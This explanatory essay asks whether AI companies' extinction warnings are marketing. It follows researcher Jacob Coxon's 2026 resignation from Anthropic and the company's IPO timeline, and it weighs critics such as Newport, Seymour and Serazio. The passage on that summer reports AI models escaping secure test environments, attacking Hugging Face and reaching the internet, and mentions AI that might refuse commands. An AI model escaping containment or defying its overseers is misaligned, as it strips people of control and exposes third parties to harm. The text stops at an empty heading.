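# The "marketing stunt" charge against AI doom warnings, and Jacob Coxon's forfeited Anthropic shares

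## Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's stock market listing

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) often warn that it could escape human control, and some of the most senior among them think it could kill everyone. Critics reply that the warnings are advertising. They argue that a machine that could end the world must be very capable, and that a company that owns one must be very valuable. These critics are treating three separate questions as one: whether the people giving the warnings believe them, whether the warnings benefit the companies, and whether the warnings are true.

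Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning of this kind, and in the next sentence he denied that it was a marketing stunt. Anthropic is a San Francisco company that former leaders of OpenAI founded in 2021. It makes the chatbot Claude and competes mainly with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market ten weeks after Coxon left.

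### Who Coxon is and what he posted

Coxon was a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics and spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model gradually learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and it produces most of the model's general ability. So Coxon's job had been to make models more capable, and he was not on a safety team.

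Coxon told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that he had moved from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety work, and that he was now leaving the industry. He had been at Anthropic for four months, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) for the news site Axios, and he left before he owned any of his equity (shares, or rights to shares, given to staff as part of their pay). That means he joined in about May, within weeks of Anthropic's first paperwork for a listing.

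On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, Coxon posted a seven-message thread on the social network X. The journalist Andy Revkin copied the thread that night, and his *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) reproduces it in full. Coxon opened by announcing his resignation and accusing both of his employers of irresponsibility. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

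Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at practically every kind of thinking. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then take over the research. Each round may go faster than the one before and be harder for people to follow. Coxon told the Journal that systems at that stage might become advanced enough to refuse commands. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

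In his second message, he wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to acquire money and influence of their own. In the third, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers, if anything, soften their language for the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

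In context, Coxon's denial is about whether his colleagues meant what they said. He vouched that they did, based on what he had heard them say in private. He did not discuss whether such talk helps Anthropic sell anything, and his colleagues' sincerity does not show that their fears are well founded.

In the rest of the thread, Coxon explained why people who believe this keep building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they trusted nobody else to act responsibly and so felt obliged to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should be launching from its Slack, the office chat program. He also objected to hurrying through alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs to slow down together, and he thought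 that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. In the last message, he asked other researchers at the labs to consider pressing for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

The thread contains no documents. Within two days a commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had produced no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring a danger, which is fair. In interviews he described colleagues who talk of "crunchtime" and "endgame", and momentous discussions on the laptops of a few engineers in San Francisco, but he alleged no misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. The headline on that interview called him a whistleblower, which is a stretch, since he gave only a forecast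 and an account of what people inside the labs believe.

### How far the post spread

The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, and Revkin linked to the Journal's report on the night of the thread. Coxon had therefore talked to a national newspaper before most people saw his posts, so he planned the announcement and meant it to be noticed.

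Coxon's resignation post drew far more attention than any earlier resignation from an AI lab. By the morning of Wednesday 9 September it had 86 million views, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Mills put the figure above 115 million that evening. By 13 September it had reached 169 million, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. X counts a view when the post appears on somebody's screen, so these figures do not measure how many people read it or how many Coxon persuaded.

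Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's resignation with two earlier departures. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg did not think Coxon's argument was obviously different from theirs. He looked instead at the audience, noting that by September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. He also raised the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

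That summer, OpenAI models had escaped a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI research. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of tests and reached the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described Coxon's thread as one of a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. Many came from people who had no intention of leaving. The Journal reported that more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement asking governments to coordinate on a way to slow development. The signatories included Coxon, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had published his own call for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon's thread.

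### The calendar of the listings

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Before an IPO, only founders, staff and invited investors hold shares. The sale raises cash for the company and gives earlier shareholders a market where they can eventually sell. In the United States, the company must first file Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Most of the form is the prospectus, which investors receive before they buy and which describes the business and its risks. A company may submit a confidential draft so that the SEC can review it before the public sees it.

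Anthropic submitted a draft filing for a stock market listing to the SEC on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) said in a short notice that the draft gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC finished its review. The notice did not include a price or number of shares.

From then on, reporters followed Anthropic's valuation, the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A private company's valuation is based on the price investors paid in its latest funding round, and Anthropic's round in May valued it at $965 billion. When a company is about to list, its valuation is a guess until the share price is set. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic could raise $100bn, ten times Europe's largest listing in decades* that an October listing could raise around $100 billion and that Anthropic's backers were working with a valuation of at least $2 trillion. Anthropic said it had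 set no target.

Anthropic postponed its listing on 7 September, the day before Coxon's thread. It planned to begin promoting the shares in mid-October and hoped to finish before the midterm elections in November, Kitson reported in *Anthropic postpones IPO until October and aims for a valuation of $2tn* (2026), citing Reuters. A public prospectus had been expected as soon as the following week. The delay meant that Coxon resigned more than a month before the promotion was due to begin, instead of just before the prospectus came out.

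The listing was delayed again, and by the end of September it was reportedly planned for November. On 26 October Anthropic (2026) announced, without naming a price, that it had filed its S-1 publicly and would list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive but do not yet hold. This was more than 50% above its May valuation but well below the $2 trillion in the late-summer reports.

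Anthropic's shares, sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June. The record is for the basic offering only, since SpaceX's total later rose to nearly $86 billion when its banks took up an option on extra shares.

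OpenAI had started the listing process at about the same time as Anthropic and then fallen behind. It is not quite clear which company filed first. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, puts OpenAI's confidential draft some weeks before Anthropic's. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reports that OpenAI disclosed the draft on 8 June, a week after Anthropic's notice, because it expected the news to leak. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI filed in May without announcing it.

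On 19 August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027, "if not sooner", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). By December the expected date was the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking private funding. In September it proposed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Both companies Coxon accused therefore had reason to care what investors thought when he posted, but only Anthropic was within weeks of selling shares to the public.

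### Why the timing looked suspicious

Coxon's thread appeared one day after the news of Anthropic's revised timetable, 48 days before the public prospectus and 72 days before the first trade. A company preparing to list its shares wants attention, and the thread brought Anthropic a great deal of it. Much of what Coxon wrote could also have served as promotion. He said AI like Anthropic's would soon "revolutionize any field overnight". He criticised two labs but was more favourable to Anthropic, saying that its people understood the stakes and telling the Journal that its safety efforts were earnest.

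That character was already part of how Anthropic sold itself. The Journal's report on the resignation noted that the company had emphasised responsible development when attracting investors and was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. The next morning, Nolan (2026) similarly wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that both labs were struggling to balance safety research and public messaging about safety against the models that win over developers and "score marketing points" ahead of an IPO.

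After Coxon denounced Anthropic's leaders, several of the company's researchers backed him in public, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That September, Amodei also published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models. Weeks later, Anthropic filed for what could have been the biggest share sale in history. Ortutay and Condon (2026) opened their Associated Press report, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, by contrasting the filing with Amodei's talk of an existential threat. They pointed out that the money could help Anthropic expand faster, and that the listing could add billions of dollars to the fortunes of Amodei and his sister and co-founder, Daniela.

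## What critics mean when they call doom warnings marketing

Calling a warning "marketing" can mean that the speaker is lying, that a company planned the warning, or just that the company gains from it. Critics often switch between these accusations within a single article, although each needs different evidence.

The insincerity claim is that the people giving the warnings do not believe them. The best evidence for it would be private messages, such as an executive joking about a danger they had described gravely on television. Evidence against it would be fears that people voiced in private, to their own detriment, or before they had anything to sell. Critics usually cite the fact that the companies keep building the technology, which is more ambiguous. That does look odd, but Coxon offered an explanation other than lying when he wrote in his thread that his colleagues at Anthropic thought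 the danger was real and trusted nobody else to build it first.

The staging claim is that a company arranged or timed a warning to help itself. A company can do this and still sincerely believe in the danger. To prove staging, a critic would need a publicity plan, an email or a witness. Dates alone are weak evidence, especially when a company warns so often that some warning will fall near any important date. Evidence that the speaker acted without the company's knowledge, or that the company tried to stop the warning, would count against staging.

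The benefit claim is that warnings help sell AI or AI shares, whatever the speaker believes or intends. Testing it requires evidence of what customers and investors bought, what they paid, and whether the warnings influenced those decisions. Some commentators think the warnings put buyers off. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) compared the industry's message to an advertisement for a microwave oven that paralyses the family that buys it.

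All three claims could be true or false whether or not the technology is dangerous. People argue about motives partly because they cannot check the danger for themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that nobody outside the labs can observe.

### GPT-2, criti-hype and the open letters

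Elon Musk, who warned about AI while developing it, was an early target of this charge. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records accusations that he issued his warnings to win a technical race or to increase sales. The survey replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before the first of these accusations appeared, and concludes that the supposed conspiracy "falls flat." The donation is decent evidence that Musk meant what he said, but it doesn't show whether his warnings also increased sales.

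A clear example of the staging claim dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI said people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw this as a deliberate effort to attract the media, while people working on AI policy largely approved.

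According to the theory in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI knew that reporters liked stories about dangerous AI and withheld the model to get more of them. The coverage would also make its safety work look more valuable. OpenAI was a non-profit, and the alleged reward was recognition, not money from a share sale. KDnuggets noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to GPT-2. That shows OpenAI wanted coverage, as most research labs do, but not that it withheld the model to get it.

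Jeremy Howard (2019), co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, took OpenAI's stated reason for withholding GPT-2 seriously in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* and worked out what the decision would achieve. He estimated that an organisation with about $100,000 could train an equivalent model, and that this would probably take at least a couple of months. Withholding GPT-2 therefore gave everyone a little time to prepare, but it also kept the model from people who might have built defences and could not afford to train their own. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

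OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, reproduced the model and said he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Sophos (2019) reported that by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Critics could fairly say that the danger had not materialised, but this does not show that the warning was dishonest. OpenAI had admitted from the start that it was not sure the decision was right.

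In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. The word describes what criticism does, whatever the critic's motives, so an accusation of criti-hype is a benefit claim and can apply to critics with nothing to sell. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, applies the word to people who base their calls for regulation on powers that AI does not have. One example is emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper calls "a wishful worry", until campaigners shifted attention to harm that such software was already doing.

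The charge reached a wider public in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems. Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. One common response was the title of a New Lines Magazine article, *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI wanted people to be alarmed. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him as saying that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises." Techdirt compares this with Joseph Bernstein's argument that people who blamed disinformation on Facebook for Brexit and Donald Trump's election were supporting Facebook's sales pitch by crediting it with enormous powers of persuasion.

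Musk and Wozniak did not work for OpenAI, so if their letter advertised its products, they presumably did not mean it to, which is consistent with the benefit claim. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction, which made it much easier to say that AI companies were advertising their own products. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* is mainly about how politicians took up that statement.

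### "Doom marketing" and the fortnight in June 2026

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), which explains the phrase as hyping products "as so good that they're bad." Katch (2026), in *Capitalist Unrealism*, quotes a longer definition, in which technology companies drum up interest from investors and the media with "harrowing claims" about the threats their own products pose. That definition covers both purpose and effect, so it combines the staging claim with the benefit claim.

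The definition came from a discussion of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but would not release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic shared it with a few organisations so they could fix their systems. At the time, Amodei was also predicting a "serious employment crisis". Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing". Altman ran Anthropic's main competitor, so he was not a neutral judge.

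Quanta Magazine (2026) made a more specific complaint that month about system cards, the documents in which AI companies voluntarily describe a model's training, failures and safety breaches. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a frightening story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated, but it left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Quanta Magazine suggested that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy." The omission is better evidence of marketing than a coincidence of dates, because it made the model look more independent than it was, though carelessness could also explain it.

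The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published before Coxon resigned, makes all three claims. In January Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The article called this "not coincidental", which suggests staging, and called the essay "a pitch deck too", which is a claim about benefit. It also judged Amodei's remedies too modest to be "the response of someone who genuinely believes" that such dangers might be a year or two away. But its next paragraph said that everyone in the AI race understands the dangers, which seems to conflict with doubting that Amodei believes in them.

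The critics' best material came from two weeks in June. Anthropic submitted its draft filing on 1 June. On 4 June it published "When AI Builds Itself", a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Fortune, they wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Scientific American quoted, they wrote that it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

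The report illustrates how a warning can also serve as promotion. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and a figure that alarms a reader worried about runaway AI will appeal to a manager who wants more software from the same staff, whether or not Favaro and Clark had that manager in mind.

On 8 June, the day it disclosed its own draft filing, OpenAI followed with *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by Altman and Pachocki (2026). The plan opens by comparing AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. It also proposes an international organisation that could coordinate the leading labs, "including slowing frontier development when needed." The Decoder noted the tension between this proposal and OpenAI's stated goal of building an automated AI researcher.

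Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, that within a fortnight both companies had published warnings, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and moved towards a stock market listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted how soon Anthropic's report followed its filing. The technology writer Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, called the coverage "a lot of free marketing."

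The dates fit the staging claim, but they would probably look much the same without any staging. Bode complained that an AI company gets the media to repeat a doomsday claim "every few weeks". If he is right, any filing would fall close to one. The fit also depends on what counts as a warning. Stan treated OpenAI's plan as a call for a global slowdown, while another critic, Cal Newport, praised the same document for reading like ordinary cheerful marketing.

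### Newport's "doom trolling"

The phrase "doom trolling" comes from *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a June 2026 New York Times essay by Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. He used it for companies that solemnly describe the harm their models will cause while acting helpless to prevent it. His main example was the report "When AI Builds Itself", which many people had taken as a call for a pause. Newport noticed that Anthropic favoured slowing down only if that were possible, and suggested that it would have to keep going as long as the least cautious developers did. He asked readers to imagine Ford warning that its pickup trucks might start bursting into flames, then adding that it could do nothing because trucks were too important to slow down.

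Newport calls AI companies monstrous if they believe their own doom warnings and keep building, and "equally monstrous" if they issue the warnings without believing them. If they really believe their systems could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, he argues, the only acceptable response is to stop work at once and lobby to make the other companies stop too. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for some other reason, perhaps to make their technology look powerful before an IPO, to attract engineers from a culture steeped in doom, or to win rules that hold back smaller competitors.

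Only the second half of Newport's dilemma is an accusation of marketing, and he does not try to prove it. The dilemma also leaves out the position Coxon attributed to his former colleagues, that the danger is real and that stopping alone would leave the field to somebody more reckless. Newport rejects this as an excuse. When American biotechnology companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, he writes, they lobbied for limits rather than rushing to clone humans before China could. He may well be right about the ethics. But people can sincerely believe a bad excuse, so continuing to build AI does not show that the developers' warnings are insincere.

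Newport did raise one fair question, which was why Anthropic released a version of Mythos with added safeguards for general use in June and not in April. One "jaded interpretation", he wrote, was that the original alarm had been a publicity stunt. Another possible explanation is that the safeguards took two months to build. The Trump administration then put the new models on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. If officials did this because they believed Anthropic's warnings about the danger, those warnings cost the company business.

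When several Anthropic employees posted in support after Coxon's thread, Newport treated their posts as sincere, and that made him angrier. He described them as building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, with no interest in stopping.

### The essays after Coxon's post

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, responded to Coxon on X by calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and saying that "techbros" had been claiming this sort of thing for more than a decade "as a PR game." Leigh Phillips quoted him in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), alongside the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose 2025 book *The AI Con* treats talk of existential risk as a scam. Calling the warnings a PR game or a scam usually implies deliberate deception, so these remarks come close to the insincerity claim.

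Seymour is more generous in his full essay, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who had publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He disputes whether they are right. Seymour argues that a language model is a fixed function with no goals of its own, and that researchers talk about its "goals" because this helps them predict its output. In his view, people who warn of doom then treat these goals as real causes that can give rise to new ones, such as self-preservation, and criti-hype exploits that mistake.

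Seymour calls the warnings a sales pitch in his title, meaning that they benefit AI companies. Insiders who say that their product could end humanity also imply that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. The risk even gives them a reason to continue, since somebody worse might otherwise build the product first. Seymour also hints that the company arranged Hubinger's statement, which he describes as "officially sanctioned, even approved." But the company may have allowed the statement without arranging it, because it judged that silencing him would look worse.

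Phillips replied in the same magazine a day later, focusing on whether the warnings were true. He accepted that the technology industry had produced expensive hype before and that earlier predictions of doom had failed. But he pointed out that wolves are real in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and that the false alarms matter because they leave people unprepared when one comes.

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, most clearly stated the claim that doom warnings benefit AI companies. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) quoted Coxon's denial and answered that danger and salesmanship "are not mutually exclusive." He argued that companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction.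 By this reasoning, AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle routine tasks such as answering emails. Serazio concluded that the warnings from Coxon, Amodei and others were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not."

Because of that phrase, evidence about motives can't refute his argument, but he still needs evidence about how buyers respond. He observes that the 2023 open letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but much else happened in those years, including large improvements in the models. Serazio's own research also somewhat weakens his case. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies thought talk of extinction helped sell AI to households, we might expect them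 to mention it in their commercials, though investors may respond differently.

Two other critics wrote as though the companies were acting on purpose. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, by the technology critic Paris Marx (2026), is one of a pair of opposing essays written for the news site Zeteo. The full headline adds "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and the line below it states that tales of rogue AI "generate press and impress potential investors." That line describes a benefit to the companies, while the headline also attributes an intention to them and so implies staging. Marx gives readers milder advice, asking them to treat the industry's warnings with some caution and not to assume that its members are the most trustworthy narrators of where AI is going.

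The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, went further, promising a look behind a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic." She called apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. People organise campaigns, so this is a staging claim as well as a benefit claim. Tenbarge said many of her followers had written that they could not see what an industry would gain by announcing that it might cause human extinction. She thought that was a fair question, and anyone making the benefit claim has to answer it. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) offered one possible gain, that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation.

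The science writer Philip Ball accepted that the people warning of doom were sincere, but argued that their fear grew out of the technology industry's own promotion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, for the British magazine Prospect, he wrote that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men who make things the rest of us cannot understand. It has succeeded so well that its members "now seem to believe this myth themselves." Ball complained that interviewers covering Coxon assumed the people making the technology must know best, and hardly asked where their ideas had come from. The blogger Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, was ruder but took a similar view, treating Coxon as deluded by his surroundings rather than as a liar.

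All five essayists make some version of the benefit claim. Marx and Tenbarge add that the companies are doing it deliberately. Seymour and Ball concede that the warners mean what they say, and Serazio's argument holds whether or not they do. Coxon's denial is a reasonable answer to Seymour's post on X, because it came right after his statement that the people building AI earnestly believe in the danger. It does not answer Serazio, whose argument doesn't depend on Coxon's colleagues lying, or Ball, who thinks their belief is part of the problem.

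Another defender of the warnings, AI researcher David Krueger, answered the same narrow version of the charge. He told Canadian members of parliament that the story of a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He argued that fears of extinction go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is a strong argument against the claim that the companies invented the fear to sell their products, although they could still profit from it. Krueger also acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

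## How a warning could raise a company's value and sales

Serazio's claim that danger can sell AI depends on four steps, any of which can fail. A company says that its product is dangerous. People who hear this conclude that the product must be powerful. They expect a powerful product to earn more money. Investors then pay more for the company's shares, and customers buy the product because they fear falling behind.

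### Where the chain can break

Listeners may not believe the warning. Investors know that a company raising money gains by sounding formidable, so they may discount what it tells them. Or they may believe the warning but learn nothing new from it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction risk from AI in 2023, so by September 2026 any investor who took the danger as a sign of value had already had three years to act on it.

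Danger also does not always imply power, as a faulty ladder shows. Whether a warning about AI makes it sound valuable depends largely on the kind of danger. A model that can break into computers has a skill that security teams will pay for, but a model that ignores instructions has a defect that makes it useless to a bank that wants help with loan applications. Coxon warned of both. His remark that AI would soon be able to hack anything makes the product sound capable, but his fear that it might refuse commands makes it sound like a poor office assistant.

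Even a powerful product may not earn more. Governments can restrict it, people it harms can sue, and customers can be scared away. Competitors may also have equally powerful products. If they do, a warning about AI in general promotes those products too and gives nobody a reason to choose Anthropic.

Finally, investors have to pay more for the shares. The risk of extinction gives them little reason to prefer a different investment, because government bonds won't pay out either if everyone dies. An investor can therefore respond to the hint of great power and ignore the catastrophe. A slowdown is different, since it would hurt some companies and their investors would live to bear the losses. Even so, when AI executives called for one in September, the analyst Gil Luria did not think shareholders would necessarily mind. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*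 (Randall, 2026) quotes him explaining that the companies were not offering to cancel their listings or stop training models.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how a warning could pay and how the gain could disappear. Suppose investors think an AI company has a 20% chance of ending up worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance of ending up worth $0.5 trillion. If they care only about the average outcome, they will value the company today at

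0.20 × $5 trillion + 0.80 × $0.5 trillion = $1.4 trillion.

The company then issues a frightening warning. Investors decide that its technology must be better than they had thought, and they raise the chance of the good outcome to 25%. Their valuation becomes

0.25 × $5 trillion + 0.75 × $0.5 trillion = $1.625 trillion.

The warning has added $225 billion, or 16%, to the company's value, though the company has not sold anything new. Each percentage point that investors add to their estimate of the chance of success raises that value by $45 billion, because the two outcomes differ so much in value. This is the strongest argument for the claim that a warning benefits the company. When much of a company's value comes from a small chance of enormous success, a slight change of opinion can change the price a lot.

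Suppose the warning also alarms legislators, who may impose restrictions that would halve the company's value. If the chance of such restrictions is q, the company is worth $1.625 trillion × (1 − q/2). This falls to $1.4 trillion when q is about 28%, and above that the company would have done better to keep quiet. Only restrictions caused by the warning count towards q, because keeping quiet would not have prevented the others.

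The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors only half believe the warning and raise the chance of success to just 22.5%, a 15% chance of restrictions is enough to cancel the gain. If instead restrictions would hurt the company only in the future where it succeeds, halving the $5 trillion and leaving the $0.5 trillion alone, the threshold rises to 36%. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic, so this arithmetic can't establish whether its warnings raised its value. But critics who count only the extra optimism leave out the loss that restrictions could cause.

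### Caution as a selling point

A company can also profit from seeming careful, even if its power impresses no one. Businesses that buy AI worry about leaks, lawsuits and embarrassing mistakes. They may prefer a supplier that describes its product's faults in detail over a competitor that says less, because the first seems more likely to have looked for them. Researchers who worry about AI may also prefer an employer who shares their concern, and hiring good researchers helps a company build better models.

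Coxon is an example of the second effect, having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Two days after his thread, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made a serious point about recruitment in a spoof list of investment risks. One listed risk was that employees might leave if the company stopped them from frightening the public on social media.

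The evidence on customers is less clear. *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* (Mawson, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. This could be because big firms trust a careful supplier, but it could equally be because Claude is good at writing software. On the day of the listing, Amodei said he hoped to show that a company could "make the right choices on safety and still build an incredibly successful company," a remark that KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record* presents as an attempt to calm worries about AI. Amodei was claiming that safety and success are compatible, which is weaker than claiming that safety causes success.

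A reputation for caution does not always help a company's sales, because competitors can copy the talk and real caution sometimes means turning customers away. In March 2026 the federal government blacklisted Anthropic on national security grounds, after the company had clashed with the Department of War over military use of Claude. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

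The two routes can also conflict. Coxon's thread might have persuaded an investor that Anthropic's technology was extraordinary. But he also accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which a cautious customer would not want to hear about a supplier.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best real case for testing whether a warning can raise a company's value and sales, because Anthropic warned about a specific ability that outsiders could partly check. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, said AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities." A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the consequences could be severe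 once such abilities spread.

It gave three examples. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

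Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, saying that it first needed safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It also withheld the details of unrepaired flaws. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that people could later check that Anthropic had the details in April.

Eleven outside partners got access at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

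The same announcement could also serve as advertising. In it, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of programming tests. The announcement listed the cloud services where participants could buy access and the prices they would pay once their credits ran out, which were $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) going into the model and $125 per million coming out. Anthropic also wrote that the abilities that made such models dangerous in the wrong hands made them invaluable for repairing software. The second step of the chain holds here, because the skill that caused alarm was also the one Anthropic could sell.

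#### Was it hype?

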